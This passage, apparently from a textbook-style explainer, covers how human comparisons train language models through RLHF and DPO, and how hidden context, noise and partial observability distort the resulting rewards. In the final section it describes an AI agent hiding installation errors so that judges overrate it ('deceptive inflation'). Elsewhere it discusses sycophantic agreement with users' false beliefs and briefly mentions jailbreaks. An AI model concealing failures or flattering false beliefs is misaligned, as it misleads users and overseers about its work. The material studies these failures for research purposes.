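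It also relies on users foreseeing what they will do. Beth, who took the long way round to avoid the doughnut shop, would delete the app if she expected to be worse off for using it. Alice, who set out for the café and ended up with a doughnut, would open the app every morning meaning to read only two posts, and the platform would count each visit as a sign that she was satisfied.

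## Comparisons used to train language models

Nobody can write a formula for a good chatbot answer, so companies that train language models show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better, much as Knox and colleagues did with clips of a delivery van. The choices of these people, usually called annotators or judges, shape how the finished model responds to everyone else.

### From a choice to a training signal

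Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, divide the standard procedure into three stages:

1. Train a language model to imitate good answers. Call the resulting policy π₀.
2. Collect comparisons and fit a *reward model*, a neural network that gives a number r(x, y) to answer y to question x, by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. Use reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score higher, with a penalty for moving away from π₀.

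The last stage looks for the policy π that maximises

the average of r(x, y) − λ × KL(π, π₀)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The solution has the exponential form again: the trained model gives answer y with probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ). Suppose π₀ gives two answers equally often, their rewards differ by 1, and λ = 0.5. After training, the model gives the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. If the reward model has the two the wrong way round, the worse answer rises to 88% instead.

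*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) is a popular method that avoids training a separate reward model. It rearranges the solution to express the reward of an answer as λ × log(π/π₀) plus a constant that depends only on the question. The constant cancels when two answers to the same question are compared, so the language model can be fitted directly to the choices.

Both procedures assume the same human model, in which all judges share one utility function, make errors that follow the logistic curve, and can see everything that makes an answer good or bad.

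### One utility for everybody

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, most obviously the judge's identity. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises American school students on applying to college, and its users say whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families. Most users are well off and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who needed the information.

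The fitted reward need not be an average over the judges or follow the majority. For example, suppose 51% of judges value three answers A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the other 49% value them at 0, 1 and 0.5. Every judge answers without error, and every pair comes up equally often.

| Answer | Value to 51% | Value to 49% | Average utility | Win rates added up | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
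| A | 10 | 0 | 5.1 | 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.49 + 1.00 = 1.49 | 0.71 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.49 + 0 = 0.49 | −0.80 |

A has by far the highest average utility and beats B and C by 51 votes to 49 each. But the reward model ranks B first, because everybody prefers B to C.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this always happens. With unlimited data and all pairs compared equally often, the fitted reward ranks answers by their average win rate against the alternatives. This is the *Borda count*, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. The reason is visible in the slope of the likelihood. At the best fit, the number of wins that the formula predicts for each answer must equal the number it really had. A higher reward always means more predicted wins, so the order of the rewards has to be the order of the win totals. (A small penalty on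 large rewards, which is sometimes needed for a solution to exist, doesn't change the order.)

The fitted rewards match the totals but not the results for individual pairs. They imply that B beats A 67% of the time, when the true figure is 49%. An analyst with thousands of votes on the same three answers would notice the error. If each pair of answers gets only one vote, the analyst can't estimate the true rate for any pair and so has nothing to check the 67% against.

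Nobody ranks C first, but including it changes the order of A and B. If the judges compare only A and B, A wins. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the company happened to show its judges.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can, in general, recover the average utility from the same votes. In the example, if the 51% valued A at 1.1 instead of 10, every vote would stay the same, but A's average utility would fall to 0.56 and B's would be the highest. A method that uses only the votes therefore cannot distinguish these two populations.

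They also show that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, independently, the standard fit correctly ranks answers by average utility. This assumption describes tired or careless judges reasonably well, but it describes the Pell Grant example poorly because the disagreement there is about one particular answer.

B may be the right answer, since it is every judge's first or second choice. A's average of 5.1 is meaningful only if one person's 10 and another person's 1 can be compared on a common scale, which choices don't provide. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The bigger problem is that the company has adopted a voting rule without choosing it, and the rule has known weaknesses. One is that judges can gain by lying. If the 51% who favour A claim to prefer C to B, the totals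 become 1.02 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.98 for B, so A wins.

Skipping the reward model, as DPO does, doesn't help. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO also follows the Borda count and that the average reward can't be learned from anonymous comparisons. It can be learned with more information about the judges. The paper finds that even a little improves the result, and that full feedback from every type of user is enough to find the policy with the highest average reward.

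### Judges with opposite tastes

If anonymous votes can't be averaged properly, an analyst might first try to identify the types of judge. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show when this is possible. In their model, each judge's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, such as its length and tone, and choices follow the logistic formula. The weights differ between judges, and the analyst wants to know the distribution of weights in the population.

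A researcher who gets only one comparison from each judge can't determine how preferences vary among the judges, however many judges there are. The proof uses a population in which half the judges have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. The two halves cancel out on every pair of answers, so the vote splits evenly. The vote would also split evenly if every judge were indifferent, or if both halves felt twice as strongly.

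The same thing happens in less symmetrical populations. Suppose that in one population 60% of judges like long answers and 40% dislike them just as much, while in a second 20% like long answers and 80% don't care and pick at random. For any pair, if judges who like long answers choose the longer one with probability p, the share of votes for it is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) in the first population and 0.2p + 0.4 in the second. These are equal for every p. A company would want to treat the two populations differently, since a chatbot that gives long answers annoys 40% of people in the first and nobody in the second.

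Asking each judge to pick the best of three answers can distinguish judges with opposing tastes from indifferent ones. For example, a short, a medium and a long answer might have utilities of −2, 0 and 2 for judges who like length, and the reverse for judges who dislike it. If the judges are split evenly between these tastes, they pick the short and long answers 44% of the time each and the medium one 12% of the time. Indifferent judges pick each answer a third of the time. The medium answer is hardly anyone's favourite, but it does well in pairs because both camps find it an acceptable compromise.

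Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 theorem in econometrics by Jeremy Fox and colleagues. One choice per judge from three or more options is enough to identify the whole spread of weights if

- extreme weights are rare enough, as they are under most familiar distributions;
- the features of the answers vary freely in every direction, including around the point where all features are zero;
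- the answers a judge sees have nothing to do with her tastes.

The reward must also be linear in the features and the noise logistic.

Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that pairwise comparisons identify a judge's weights if she answers enough of them on sufficiently varied pairs. Raheja and Pochhi therefore overstate the result in their survey when they report that pairwise comparisons can't identify types and that rankings of three or more are necessary. The number of answers needed grows with the number of features, however, so for a reward model with a realistic number of features it may be more than anyone will give.

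They tested the idea with simulated judges, each of whom made a single choice between phrases. Each judge had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the probability that each judge belongs to each type and training one language model per type on the choices, weighted by those probabilities. The table gives the share of held-out choices that the best of the trained models got right for each personality.

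| Training | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| Types inferred from pairs | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Types inferred from threes | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Types known in advance | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Three-way comparisons work better than pairs for the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap between inferred and known types remains. In another test, the researchers drew simulated answers from real opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions per person. Inferring types raised average accuracy only from 73.0% to 73.5%. Each simulated person answered at random in the proportions of their country's whole sample, so none had the consistent set of opinions that a real person presumably has.

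A company that knows the types still has to decide what to do for a user whose type it doesn't know. Chidambaram and colleagues choose the policy that minimizes the worst-off group's regret. In the three-answer example, that policy is A, under which nobody loses more than 1, while the 51% would lose 9 under B. But the rule requires both groups' losses to be on the same scale. In practice the scale comes from the noise, so a group whose members choose more consistently will appear to care more.

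Forced choices add another ambiguity, because many judges who find two answers equally good must still pick one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether a divided vote shows lasting differences between judges, ties hidden by the forced choice, or both. The 60/40 and 20/80 populations show why votes alone may not answer this question. A "no preference" button would help distinguish them, at least if the 80% pressed it.

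### Scoring the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing who the judges are. Their *distributional* reward model gives each answer a range of possible utilities instead of a single number. In the simpler version this is a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

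where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide curve means that the utility of the answer depends on something the model can't see. More data don't make it narrower, because it isn't there to represent a shortage of data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on comparisons by real people, using a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. The judges had followed instructions to pick the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers mixed the halves together and removed the labels, so the reward model had no information about which instruction applied. The share of the variation in utility that the model attributed to the answers themselves was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone. For the mixture it fell to 0.53, which indicated that the choices also depended on hidden context.

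They then looked at *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. For each one, they checked whether the reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe refusal.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
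| Standard, mixed data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional (bell curve), by its mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Distributional (bell curve), cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Distributional (separate levels), by its mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional (separate levels), cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

"Cautious" scoring rates an answer by the 1st percentile of its possible scores. For example, a harmful answer might have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, because it is both very helpful and very harmful, while a refusal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its 1st percentile is −3.7 and the refusal's is −1.2, so cautious scoring ranks the refusal higher.

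This is good evidence that a reward model can detect a conflict between criteria in real comparisons, and that detecting it is useful. All of the gain comes from cautious scoring, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when scored by their means. The researchers also tested only the scoring of existing answers and didn't train a chatbot on the scores. Cautious scoring also suits jailbreaks better than the Pell Grant. Information about the grant is very valuable to some students and a slight nuisance to the rest, so a model that scores every answer by its least satisfied readers would again favor leaving it out.

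### The wrong noise

The logistic curve can matter, even though it is the part of the human model that people tend to worry about least. A result about *sycophancy*, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with whatever the user already believes, shows how. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider a user who has stated something false, where some possible answers agree with him and others correct him. They prove that when training moves the language model only slightly, agreement becomes more common if the agreeing answers have the higher average reward, and less common if the correcting answers do.

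So it would be useful to predict that average from the raw votes. If the Bradley-Terry formula is right, the gap in average reward exactly equals the log-odds of the vote, averaged over every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer. If the formula is wrong, this prediction can fail. Their counterexample has two agreeing answers, a and b, and two correcting ones, c and d.

| Pair | Weight | Agreeing answer wins | Log-odds |
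|---|---|---|---|
| a against c | 12.5% | 41.4% | −0.35 |
| a against d | 4.2% | 12.6% | −1.94 |
| b against c | 62.5% | 35.6% | −0.59 |
| b against d | 20.8% | 98.0% | +3.89 |
| Average | | 48.4% | +0.32 |

The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the fitted reward is 0.07 higher for correction, so training would make the chatbot slightly less sycophantic.

The other average in the table already suggested this result, since agreeing answers win slightly less than half of these comparisons. The fit has to match win totals, as in the Borda result, and a 98% vote adds little more to a total than a 90% vote. But the log-odds of a 98% vote are nearly twice as large, so such votes dominate the average log-odds. The example therefore reverses only one summary of the votes, and someone who had counted wins would have guessed right. Counting wins can also mislead, however. Shapira and colleagues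 prove that even when the formula is exactly right, agreeing answers can win almost every comparison and still have the lower average reward, if a few of them are bad enough.

The judges in the example also have cyclic preferences. They prefer c to b, d to c 94% of the time, and b to d. No shared utility function produces this cycle, whatever the shape of the noise.

A simpler case shows the effect of random clicks alone. Five agreeing answers are each compared only with the same correction. Four have a utility 1 higher than the correction's, and the fifth, which is dangerous, has a utility 5 lower, so the agreeing answers are worse by 0.2 on average. All judges share these utilities and choose by the logistic formula, except that one time in ten they click at random without reading. Each of the four good answers then wins 71% of its comparisons, and the dangerous one wins 5.6%. An analyst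 who doesn't know about the random clicks infers rewards, relative to the correction, of 0.89 for each good answer and −2.82 for the dangerous one. These average +0.14, so the agreeing answers wrongly appear better than the correction on average. Random clicks distort the estimate most where the judges would otherwise be nearly unanimous, because a 5.6% win rate implies a much smaller difference in reward than the 0.7% that careful judges would have produced.

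Shapira and colleagues give a condition under which the average log-odds can be trusted. If the fitted probabilities are off by ε on average, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, agreement has the higher fitted reward whenever the average log-odds exceed ε / (δ(1 − δ)). Their counterexample has votes as lopsided as 98%, so δ is 0.02, and the fit would have had to be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points on average for the average log-odds of 0.32 to meet this condition.

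Some newer methods don't fix the size of the noise in advance. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two of them. MixDPO learns a spread of sensitivities over the population, so the overall curve is a mixture of logistic curves and need not be logistic itself. Adaptive Preference Scaling fits a separate scale to each comparison, which amounts to letting β vary and would help with a judge who is sometimes in a hurry. But the paper does not treat a fitted scale as a measurement of the judges' noise, because people may also disagree about a vague question or have different tastes. According to the paper, differences in the length of answers can also change the fitted scale even when the strength of preference is the same. In the clicking example, an analyst who allowed for random clicks would have to find six unknowns, the clicking rate and five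 rewards, from only five percentages.

### Reward models and false beliefs

Factual questions let researchers check a reward inferred from real people's comparisons against a right answer, which is rarely possible in this field. Shapira and colleagues took questions from public quizzes and either added a mistaken guess by the user or had the user challenge the chatbot's answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The researchers then scored the answers with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

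For roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward. The share was similar for three reward models of very different sizes. The researchers then had another language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others, as predicted.

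The judges' choices were real, but a language model wrote the test answers under instructions either to support the user or to be accurate. These instructions may produce different tones as well as different facts, and Shapira and colleagues concede that the reward models may partly have been responding to an encouraging style. They also propose a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief, and prove that it changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing extra sycophancy. They haven't tested the correction, and applying it requires already knowing which beliefs are false.

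Judges may reward agreement with an error because they find it kinder or, as Shapira and colleagues also suggest, because they share the error. A judge who wants the truth but believes that muscle turns into fat will mark down an answer that denies it, and the reward model will learn from her ratings to penalize the correct answer.

### What the judge cannot see

Siththaranjan and colleagues count incomplete information as a kind of hidden context, but they mainly have in mind facts available to the judge and not to the machine, such as the day of the week. The reverse, where the machine has information that the judge lacks, may be more worrying as language models do longer tasks on their own. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Leon Lang and colleagues, 2024) studies judges who see only part of what the machine did. In one example, something goes wrong while an AI agent is installing software,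 and if the agent hides the error message, the judge thinks it did well.

In their human model, the judge looks at what she can see, forms a belief about what happened, and chooses by the logistic formula according to the average value under that belief. Suppose a working installation is worth 10 and a failed one 0, and a judge who sees no message thinks it 90% likely that the installation worked. She compares three scripts:

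- The plain script works 80% of the time, prints an error when it fails and otherwise prints nothing.
- The silent script works 60% of the time and never prints anything.
- The wordy script works 80% of the time and always prints a long report that proves what happened. Reading it costs the user 0.5.

| Script | True value | Overrated by | Underrated by | Value to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
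| Plain | 8 | 0 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Silent | 6 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 9 |
| Wordy | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |

The judge likes the plain script least, although it is the best of the three. The silent script looks better than the plain one because the judge overrates it more, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. The wordy script is an example of *overjustification*, which lowers a script's real value to make the judge underrate it less.

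They prove that these are the only two ways for training to go wrong here, provided that what happened fully determines what the judge sees. A policy's apparent value to the judge is its true value, plus the average overrating, minus the average underrating. If the policy that looks best is not the best, its true value is lower than that of the best policy, but its apparent value is at least as high. It must therefore be overrated more than the best policy, underrated less, or both. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anybody, because training reinforces whatever the judge prefers, and she prefers the script without error messages.

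An analyst who knows the judge's beliefs can correct for them. From her choices, he learns that she values silence 9 points more than a printed error. If he knows that she takes silence to mean a 90% chance that the installation worked, he can calculate that a working installation is worth 9 / 0.9 = 10 points more than a failed one. He has the full record of each run, so he can then value the plain script at 8 and the silent one at 6, although the judge would have ranked them the other way round.

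This doesn't always work. Suppose some installations leave a security hole that never shows on the judge's screen. Her choices then depend only on the average value of the outcomes with and without the hole, as the walker's did at the bridge, so we can't infer from them how much a hole matters to her. Lang and colleagues describe exactly which differences between reward functions remain undetectable, and in some problems there are none.

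The correction also requires the analyst to know what the person making the comparison believed. An analyst who wrongly assumes that this belief was 90% will misjudge the value of a working installation, much like the analyst who knew more about the bridge than the walker did.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Lang and Patrick Forré relax the requirement that the analyst know the judge's beliefs exactly. Under their conditions, the analyst only needs a model of beliefs that *covers* hers, meaning that it is rich enough to represent them along with whatever she values. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large pretrained neural network, which may already contain most of the concepts that a judge would use. Whether they contain her particular misunderstandings is an empirical question. A richer set of concepts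 is more likely to include those misunderstandings, but it also allows more explanations of the same choices, and the analyst may need many more comparisons to decide between them.
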